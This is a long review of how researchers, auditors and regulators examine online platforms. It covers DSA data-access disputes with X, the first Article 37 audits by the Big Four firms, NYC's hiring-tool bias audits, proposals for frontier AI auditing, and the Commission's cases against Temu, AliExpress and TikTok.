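Platforms differ greatly in how often they approve researchers' applications for public data. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports figures from another conference talk showing that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The figures come from a project at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute that asks researchers what happened to their applications. Researchers with a complaint may be more likely to respond, but this should affect both platforms. Since the legal conditions are the same, the difference probably comes mainly from how the companies apply them.

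Approval does not guarantee all the data either. Of the 27 people in the Irish survey who had applied to a platform's own access programme, two received everything they asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received nothing.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It attributed €40 million of this to X's treatment of researchers who wanted public data. The reasoning became public early because a US House committee obtained the decision by subpoena and published it in January 2026.

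According to Marsh and Seiling, the Commission found from X's records that the company had no defined process for assessing applications for five months after the duty took effect, and approved none in that time. X later had three employees working on applications part time. They often asked for more information about one point and then rejected the application on another. X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024, but the published version blacks out the figures for most other months.

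The decision also settles, for now, several disputes about who qualifies. X had turned down people outside the EU and people without an institution, and had demanded that projects deal "directly and exclusively" with risks in the EU. The Commission rejected all three conditions. For example, a researcher in the US can collect posts about elections worldwide if the comparison helps explain threats to elections in the EU. The Commission also held that charging for access unlawfully restricts research, and that X's contractual ban on scraping contradicts Article 40(12). Eligible researchers can scrape a platform's public data without asking first, but they have to show that they are eligible if the platform blocks them.

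X, its parent company xAI Holdings and Elon Musk each challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026, as Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports. If they win, the court could overturn the Commission's reading of Article 40(12) along with the fine.

X nevertheless submitted a plan to correct the breaches, which the Commission accepted on 16 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists X's commitments to process applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and stop forbidding them to scrape public data. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had called the plan insufficient, largely because of how X proposed to audit the changes, and the Commission clarified several points before accepting it.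 X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, so it is too early to say whether access has improved.

### Suing a platform for access

Researchers in Germany have found that suing a platform is faster than waiting for the Commission to act. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, wanted to use X's public data to look for coordinated manipulation around Hungary's 2026 election. X refused, and the group sued. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court ordered X to provide access until 30 June, with no limit on the number of queries.

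Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for the nonprofit and the legal organisation that supported it, explain the ruling in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. The court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right of their own, which they can enforce without the Commission. It also treated the refusal as a civil wrong, so the researchers could sue in Berlin instead of Ireland, where X has its EU base and losing a case can be very expensive. The court rejected X's arguments that only individuals can be researchers and that the nonprofit was a political activist group.

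The nonprofit had lost an earlier case over data on German elections because it waited too long to sue, and German courts grant urgent orders only to applicants who act quickly. The second time, it gave X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

Other German courts do not have to follow the ruling, and courts elsewhere may disagree. Peers notes that EU case law has not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA. The ruling also covers only public data, and researchers who want other data need a coordinator's approval.

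### What the research tools leave out

Researchers with access to a platform's data may still get an incomplete picture of the platform. Bekavac and Palmieri tested this with simulated users during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They recorded every post that Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's "For You" feed showed these accounts, then looked for the same posts in Meta's Content Library and TikTok's research API. They summarise the results in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (2026).

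Meta's library left out 49% of the Instagram posts because their authors had too few followers. On TikTok, 18% to 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts. The share missing from real users' feeds could be different.

Missing posts can badly distort a study of harmful content. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommended posts break the rules and TikTok later removes 40 of them. A researcher who uses the API a month later finds 10 rule-breaking posts among the remaining 960, or about 1%, although the rate was 5% when users saw the recommendations. The researcher's estimate falls further below the original rate as TikTok removes more of the rule-breaking posts.

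The tools also leave out information about each post. TikTok's API provides 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser, and Meta's provides 100 of 236 for an Instagram post. The missing fields include labels for AI-generated content and flags showing that the platform had reduced a post's visibility, which researchers need to study the algorithm. Many of the others may be technical details that don't interest researchers.

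In its action plan, X promises "appropriate volumes of data" but does not define "appropriate". Bekavac and Palmieri want the audit of the plan to compare what X's API delivers with what users see, as they did for Instagram and TikTok. This comparison requires data that the platform has not selected, which is a strong argument for protecting scraping even where an official tool exists.

### Privacy, security and the meaning of "data"

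Platforms say that their data are sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a real precedent for this concern. An academic used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and passed the data to a political consultancy.

The objection that data are too sensitive to share is weak for public data. X sold much the same access to anyone who could pay $5,000 a month, so it can hardly refuse researchers who have to meet security conditions on those grounds. Platforms do not sell viewing histories or data from private groups in this way, so this reply does not work for them. Here the DSA relies on the coordinator's checks and on secure environments, and researchers may underestimate how strict these will be. In the Irish survey, 67% thought an API would suit their project, while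 only 33% expected to use a secure environment run by the platform and 33% one run by a third party.

Companies and researchers also disagree about what counts as "data", a word that neither the DSA nor the detailed rules on access define. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examines what companies told the Commission when it was drafting those rules. Amazon and Booking.com argued that "data" should mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to providing raw data. Meta argued that a platform should not have to create data it does not already have. The final rules give a broad list of examples, including internal documents and the results of in-house experiments.

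The definition determines which questions researchers can answer. A table of likes and views shows what spread on a platform, but not why. The results of in-house experiments would show the algorithm's effect much more directly. An internal memo might explain why managers chose a particular ranking, but researchers could not ask for it under Amazon's definition.

Meta's objection is more reasonable, because building new systems to record data can be expensive and the law lets a platform reply that it does not have the data. But a company could avoid scrutiny by not keeping records of its most controversial decisions.

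Researchers also have to name the data they want without knowing what a company holds. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025) discusses this problem. To address it, the rules require each platform to publish a data catalogue, though researchers may also request data that it does not list. The catalogues vary widely. According to Annabell, TikTok's and Amazon's consist mainly of numerical measures, while the fashion retailer Zalando's also covers experiments and moderation documents. At the September conference, Weller called the catalogues superficial so far. A vague catalogue makes a refusal more likely, because applicants who cannot describe the data precisely will struggle to show that the data are necessary.

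### The UK and the United States

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the UK government to create its own system of data access for researchers who study online safety, but the government has not yet done so. A taskforce funded by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, spent a year considering how such a system could work. Boutopoulou, its report's lead author, summarised the proposals in September 2026.

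The taskforce recommends developing three routes to data at the same time. It wants regulators to give clearer guidance on scraping soon, with a legal safe harbour to follow later. It also wants common standards for data donation and, eventually, a way for people to share their data with researchers continuously. For data that neither method can reach, it proposes an independent body between researchers and platforms.

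Such a body might avoid some of the problems with Article 40(4). It could learn what each platform holds and prepare datasets for many projects, whereas an EU coordinator assesses each application separately. But the government still has to decide who would pay for it, how it would run and what powers it would have over platforms. Until then, researchers in the UK can apply under the DSA only if their work concerns risks in the EU, which rules out studies that concern only British users.

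The United States has no general law requiring platforms to share data with researchers. Senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would create one. The version first introduced in 2021 would have had the National Science Foundation approve research projects and required platforms to supply the data. For now, researchers in the United States depend on company programmes, volunteers and their own tests. Their main legal protection is the narrower reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act since *Van Buren*.

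American politics has also made the work riskier for people in Europe. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee presented the decision against X as evidence of censorship, although this part of the decision concerned only access to public posts. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues add that the committee has published documents naming European disinformation researchers and that the US government has imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved in enforcing the DSA.

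## Audits that companies must commission

Outside researchers struggle to get platforms' data, but firms that audit the same platforms under the DSA have a legal right to access their documents, staff and systems. In a compliance audit, the company chooses and pays the auditor, who gives an opinion on whether the company met a duty set by law. For example, the auditor checks whether the company assessed the risk of a feed harming teenagers as the law requires, not whether the feed harms them, as a researcher might. The auditor could conclude that the company complied without examining the feed.

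*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) models such audits on those of company accounts. Investors can't inspect a company's books, so they rely on an outsider to check the books against published standards and reach a definite result. The auditor of an algorithm can test it directly or check the quality of the company's own tests. The paper's procedure takes the second approach, partly because auditors who ran their own tests would have to judge their own work. But this works only if the company tested for the right faults. All six authors were affiliated with BABL AI, which carries out such audits.

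### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform and search engine to commission an audit at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out most of the procedure.

1. The company chooses an auditor and checks its expertise and independence. The auditor cannot have sold the company related services in the previous year, work for a fee that depends on the result, or stay for more than ten years. It may already audit the company's accounts.
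2. The company describes its internal controls and the benchmarks by which it judges its own compliance. It must also give the auditor access to all the data, staff, premises and test environments that the audit requires.
3. The auditor examines the evidence on each duty. It must always test the company's internal controls, but it has to test the algorithms themselves only if it has reasonable doubts or considers a test necessary.
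4. The auditor grades compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.
5. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes. The company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

The DSA requires the company to publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. The company can remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission and the national coordinator receive the full version.

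The first audit period for ChatGPT and the other services designated in August 2026 starts four months after designation, and the report is due within a year of that start. The first Article 37 audit of a chatbot should therefore be complete by about the end of 2027.

### How the auditors treat algorithms

Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which appeared in late 2024. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the firms were reluctant to decide what the law means. In its report on Facebook, EY mostly copied the text of each duty as the standard to be met, and added Meta's definitions where they existed. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta took this to mean at least seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block.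 EY could check whether Facebook applied that rule, but it had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation, so it did not say whether the threshold was too high. Publishing the number is still useful, because outsiders can now dispute it.

The auditors were even more cautious about algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any opinion or assurance about how the platform's algorithms were designed, run or monitored. It explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. Holznagel reasonably replies that these risks are a reason to examine them. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

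In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) read about 180 pages from the first public reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to compare how auditors checked three duties that depend on algorithms.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed is chosen | Compared recommendations before and after changing the setting | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to find | Could not establish that the setting worked throughout the year |
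| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age users state; Meta showed stated minors no adverts | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors |
| Target no adverts by sensitive data such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that contracts made others responsible for the data used | Tested that the system blocked adverts containing banned keywords |

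*How auditors checked three duties, from Solarova and colleagues.*

The same legal duty led to very different checks, even within one firm. A banned-keyword filter, for instance, cannot reveal whether an advertiser reaches people with an illness through their viewing habits. Solarova and colleagues also found that where KPMG admitted it lacked evidence, it gave TikTok negative conclusions, while EY gave positive ones despite similar difficulties. If this is typical, companies have a reason to prefer auditors who admit less. But the pattern comes from only four reports, and the confidential versions may contain tests the public ones omit. The sample also leaves out X, whose first auditor was the most critical.

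### Adding tests of behaviour

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also use simulated users. To test the ban on profiling minors, auditors would create one set of users aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and EU countries. Each simulated user would spend up to an hour a day on the platform for 20 days, and the auditors would count the adverts that matched the user's interests. The same method could test whether turning off profiling changes a feed.

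Under their proposed decision rule, an auditor would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless the minors saw significantly fewer matching adverts than the adults. A test with few accounts will often miss a real difference, so a small audit could lead to a false finding against a platform that obeys the law. With a very large sample, a platform could pass even if it profiles minors only slightly less than adults. The group's own audit of TikTok used a better comparison, between accounts of the same age with different interests. An auditor could also add identical control accounts and decide in advance how large an effect would count as profiling.

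Such tests don't cover staffing, security or how a company handles complaints, so Solarova and colleagues want them to supplement the existing audits. Unlike outside researchers, an official auditor could also check the results against TikTok's logs of the adverts it showed to real minors.

Testing behaviour can also reveal problems that a compliance audit is not required to find. All eight platforms in the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* comparison passed on the disclosure of commercial content, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently. Platforms only have to give users a way to declare such content, so TikTok can pass by offering a button, even though very few of the creator adverts in the group's TikTok audit were labelled.

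### Withheld opinions and a change of auditor

The DSA's most important duties for large platforms are to assess and reduce systemic risks, under Articles 34 and 35. In the first round of audits, the auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress gave no conclusion on some of these duties because the Commission was already investigating. An industry group that includes the Big Four had recommended this, arguing that the Commission might have evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this practice in Article 37. The argument is also weak, because new evidence can overturn any audit opinion, and an auditor could state a conclusion with that caveat.

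FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave its conclusions even on duties the Commission was investigating. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that FTI found X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never produced it. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating.

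The DSA allows a company to change auditors, and regular changes can protect auditors' independence. But of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. X's motives are unknown, though other auditors will have noticed that the firm X replaced had been the most critical.

The published overall opinions are hard to interpret because a platform with one minor breach gets the same negative opinion as a platform with twenty serious ones. In the second round, 19 of 21 services received a negative overall opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Yet KPMG (2026) reports that only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% the year before. These figures can both be right because a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 50 duties and an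 independent 6% chance of failing each, it would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.94⁵⁰) of failing at least one.

The fall from 11% to 6% may reflect better compliance, but withheld conclusions could also explain part of it. KPMG's three percentages add up to 100, so they seem to exclude duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. BDO withheld judgement on duties that FTI had graded negative, so X's failures on those duties would have dropped out of the count.

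### The reports of late 2026

Most of the 2026 reports came out at the end of November, and some are still missing. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of minors with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. These guidelines give auditors a more specific standard than the law's requirement of "appropriate and proportionate measures".

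Pornhub again refused to verify all its users' ages, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and, for the second year running, graded Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. An auditor can evidently contradict the company that pays it and keep the job, but Pornhub has not changed its policy despite the two negative grades.

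In 2024 KPMG, TikTok's first auditor, declined to conclude whether TikTok had properly assessed the risk that its feed draws users into long runs of videos on subjects such as sadness and body image. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower in scope. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions to commission a bias audit every year. Employers must also post the results publicly and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

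The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 women (20%) and 300 of 1,000 men (30%), the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

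US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The ratio is less precise when the groups are small. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.57 to 0.78. With 100 in each, it runs from 0.41 to 1.09, which includes 1, the ratio when both groups are selected at the same rate. Even an exact ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

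Few employers seem to have published an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of such tools. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law. Some employers may not use these tools at all. The law also covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

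The New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025 it called enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 cases at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Complaints are a poor way to find other cases, because applicants often don't know that software has screened them.

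### Outside assessment of frontier AI

Most rules for the most advanced AI models don't require an audit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if the company searches for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help create more.

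California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors but not to hire any. They must explain their use of assessors in a published safety framework and state how far outsiders took part in assessing each new frontier model. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

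In Congress, the VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, would help to build a private profession of evaluators. It would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluation and set up a committee to recommend how evaluators could become certified. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would instead make the government the main tester by requiring developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

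*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is the fullest recent plan for such a profession. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded an institute to promote these audits. Under the paper's proposal, companies would give independent auditors secure access to non-public information so that they could check the companies' safety claims and practices. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a short audit of particular systems to continuous checking that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor. Stating the level would show readers how far to rely on an auditor's opinion, which the DSA's three grades do not show.

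### False assurance and its remedies

A weak audit can be worse than none if a favourable opinion persuades regulators or the public to stop scrutinising the company. Before the first DSA reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms might reduce ambitious research methods to standard procedures. Much of what Holznagel and Solarova's group found fits that warning.

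Financial auditing has had the same problem for far longer. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it, and approved its accounts. Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and created a board to inspect audits of listed companies. The board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It picks many of these audits because they look risky, and missing evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But these gaps occurred even though financial auditors have agreed standards, licences and legal liability. Albert adds that the UK regulator fined BDO, X's new auditor, in 2025 for faking audit evidence in work unrelated to X.

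Supporters of compliance audits reply that an immature profession can improve. Lam and colleagues call for public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and published results. They also list legal liability for false assurance and government selection of auditors as possible safeguards. The case for public criteria is the strongest, because without them the auditors of Facebook used Meta's definitions. Accreditation alone would help less, because the Big Four already employ qualified accountants. A useful licence would have to test whether auditors can examine an algorithm.

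Liability that punishes only wrong opinions could encourage auditors to give none. According to Albert, auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risks partly because they feared that the Commission would later contradict them. A firm that gives no opinion avoids this danger and still gets paid. Regulators would have to penalise unjustified silence as well as careless approval.

None of these reforms changes who chooses the auditor. The best evidence on how that choice affects audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked.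 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. The regulator could also check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. An impact ratio or a count of adverts shown to minors can be checked in much the same way, but nobody can check whether a platform assessed a risk "diligently" until that word is defined. Even an auditor chosen by the regulator would need a standard for such duties that the company had not written.

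## Regulators' own tests and the use of findings in enforcement

EU law requires the largest online platforms to assess their risks "diligently", and the European Commission decides what diligence requires. In 2026 it fined two online marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, for assessing their risks badly. Tests contributed to both cases. Regulators can use the same methods as outside researchers and can also demand company records, but the company can see their evidence, reply to it and appeal any decision against it.

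### From a lead to a re-test

A case under the DSA goes through roughly these stages, though some can overlap or repeat.

| Stage | What happens | What the evidence has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | A researcher, consumer group or journalist reports a problem, or the company's own risk assessment has a gap | Give a plausible reason to look further |
| Request for information | The Commission demands documents and data, and can fine a company for misleading answers | Fill the gaps that outsiders could not |
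| Test or inspection | The Commission runs tests, visits offices or orders access to databases and algorithms | Record what happened in enough detail for others to check |
| Preliminary findings | The Commission tells the company which duties it seems to have broken | Tie each fact to a specific duty |
| Defence | The company examines the file and replies in writing | Survive other explanations |
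| Decision | The Commission can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Prove the breach well enough for a court |
| Remedy | The company submits an action plan | Define what success would look like |
| Re-test | The regulator checks whether anything has changed | Be comparable with the first test |

*Stages of a DSA case against a very large platform.*

Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*, points out that none of this has a fixed timetable. A company can also settle by offering changes that the Commission then makes legally binding. The law firm Loyens & Loeff lists two such settlements in 2025, one with AliExpress and one with TikTok over its archive of adverts.

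Nobody can rerun a past test on a live feed, so the original record has to be detailed enough to make up for that. It should include the platform's full responses, the time, each account's settings and history, and every step of the analysis, stored so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Volunteers' screenshots, like those in the Instacart study, might be enough to start an investigation, but in a contested case the company's lawyers would ask who took each one and which ones the testers left out.

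The company's right to see the evidence conflicts with the regulator's need for secrecy. Commission officials say they keep their methods for testing TikTok secret so that platforms cannot game them, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. TikTok needs to see how the test was run to show that a faulty script produced the result, but it may then learn to recognise the next test.

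In *DMA Public Consultation Alphabet September 2025* (2025), Google makes a related complaint about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that restricts how the most powerful digital companies treat rivals and customers. Google objects that only a company's lawyers can read the full file, in a data room with restrictive conditions. Lawyers may well miss a flaw in a technical test, so the company should be able to send an independent expert with them. The regulator could then disclose complete logs from test accounts it has retired, and use different accounts next time.

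A regulator also has to prove a breach, which is different from proving harm. A platform that diligently assessed the risk from dieting videos and took reasonable precautions has not broken the DSA, even if a teenager becomes ill after watching hundreds of them. If it never assessed the risk, it has broken the law even if nobody was hurt, so an experiment that finds no effect on users would not clear it of that charge.

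### The regulators' technical staff

The Commission's specialists work at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), part of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. ECAT opened in April 2023 with a planned staff of about 30. Its tasks, listed in the European Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2026), include inspecting algorithms, running technical tests and advising on secure access to data. ECAT publishes research, but its tests for enforcement cases are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge their quality.

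France's Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN), founded in 2020, is a team of around 20 that builds tools for other French authorities, such as the competition and data protection regulators. It cannot punish anyone, but a 2021 law lets it collect public data from platforms automatically for experiments, and platforms cannot cite their terms of service to stop it. *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024), by Godinot and colleagues, some of them at PEReN, examines audits of platforms that may change their answers. They proved that if the platform's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries can beat random sampling at estimating, for example, a gap in approval rates between men and women.

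Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has several hundred people working on online safety, though many are not technical staff. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can require a company to run a test or demonstrate an algorithm while Ofcom watches remotely. For example, it could ask a platform to show what its feed would recommend to a 14-year-old with a given viewing history. Ofcom then doesn't have to create convincing fake accounts, but the company runs the test itself and so knows it is being tested.

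To inform its rules, Ofcom commissioned and published *One Click Away* (2024), a study by the Network Contagion Research Institute. It examined more than 37,000 results from five search engines for terms related to self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. About 22% of the results led in one click to content that encouraged or glorified these behaviours. The search terms included coded language that many users would not know, so the study does not measure how often ordinary searches produce such results.

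### Test purchases from Temu

The European Commission sent Temu requests for information in June and October 2024, opened formal proceedings at the end of October, and fined the company €200 million on 28 May 2026. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the evidence, which included Temu's risk assessments and replies, information from third parties, and data from customs and market surveillance authorities. An independent testing organisation had also bought products from the site for the Commission. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child.

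The Commission used the purchases to show that Temu's 2024 assessment had "seriously underestimated" how often customers would come across illegal products. It did not fine Temu for selling dangerous chargers. A small test can refute an assessment that is far too optimistic. Suppose a marketplace claims that 1% of its chargers are unsafe, and a regulator buys 50 at random. If the claim were true, there would be only about a 1.4% chance of three or more failing.

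The calculation works only for a random sample. If the testers picked chargers that looked suspicious, we could not use the failure rate, however high, to estimate what share of all chargers on Temu are unsafe. In its announcement, the Commission gives no percentages and does not explain how the testers chose the products. The customs and market surveillance data also showed high rates of illegal products in the categories tested, but inspectors often concentrate on suspicious goods too.

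The Commission also found that Temu had not properly assessed how its recommender system and its payments to influencers could spread illegal products. For this finding, it did not have to prove that the recommender had actually increased their spread.

Temu called the fine disproportionate. It said in a statement that the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). This is a poor defence against the charge, because the duty already applied in 2024 and the Commission had also considered an interim assessment from 2025. But it is a fair point about the remedy, since an old test cannot show what Temu needs to fix now.

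The Commission accepted Temu's action plan on 26 October 2026. Under the plan, Temu will analyse its own risks, use "reliable metrics" to check its safeguards, and examine whether its recommender system spreads illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) adds that Temu must produce an interim risk assessment for the six months to 30 November.

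The plan mainly requires Temu to measure the problem. A second set of findings, from 17 November and still preliminary, addresses whether Temu's safeguards work. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* describes weak moderation and ineffective product checks and seller penalties.

Nine days later, Temu settled a separate case under consumer law. It promised to stop using fake discounts, messages such as "almost sold out", and games that customers had to play to enter the shop, according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026). National authorities can check some of these promises by opening the app, which is much easier than deciding whether a risk assessment is diligent.

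### AliExpress and what it promoted

The European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million on 20 July 2026, the largest fine so far under the Digital Services Act. The decision covers the company's safeguards as well as its risk assessment, according to the Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). AliExpress had overestimated how well its system detected illegal products and underestimated its moderators' workload, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record 550 million* (2026).

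The Commission also seems to have tested what the site promoted. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's tests found the recommender and advertising systems promoting illegal products to shoppers before moderators removed them. The timing matters because a company that counts only removals could report success even if thousands of people had already seen each product. The tests' size and method are not public, so we cannot use them to estimate how common the problem was.

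AliExpress called the decision disproportionate and said it was reviewing its options, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine*. The Commission had accepted AliExpress's commitments on other matters in June 2025, but on the same day it issued the preliminary findings that led to the fine, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*.

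### TikTok's feed

The case against TikTok is the closest to an algorithm audit, but it has not produced a final decision or a fine. The European Commission opened proceedings in February 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, concerns features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The July findings concern the protection of minors. The findings of 6 November concern the "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed responds to someone's interest in, say, weight loss by showing more and more videos about it.

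Commission officials say they obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and examined roughly 20,000 videos. Specialists in mental health and in system design helped them. The officials deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day". Martin quotes one official as saying the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

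The Commission says that TikTok's measures to vary the feed do not work well enough, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Evidence for these claims would have to come from tests of the feed or from TikTok's records of real users. The officials spoke of testing, so the case probably relies at least partly on such tests. They have not said how they chose the videos or whether simulated users watched them. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

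Part of the case can be made without a test, from TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. The assessment describes "dispersion" models meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that could be harmful if repeated. Isola points out that it does not specify how much repetition these models allow. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that do not break the rules, so a user could see ten sad videos in a row without affecting the number of removals.

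TikTok may have much better evidence. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal review showing that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users as a control group, who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok assigned that group at random, comparing it with everyone else would measure the effect of the changes on millions of real people, which no outside test could do. It is not publicly known whether the Commission has these results.

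Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want to see, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test its algorithm regularly. TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply.

### Google's ranking

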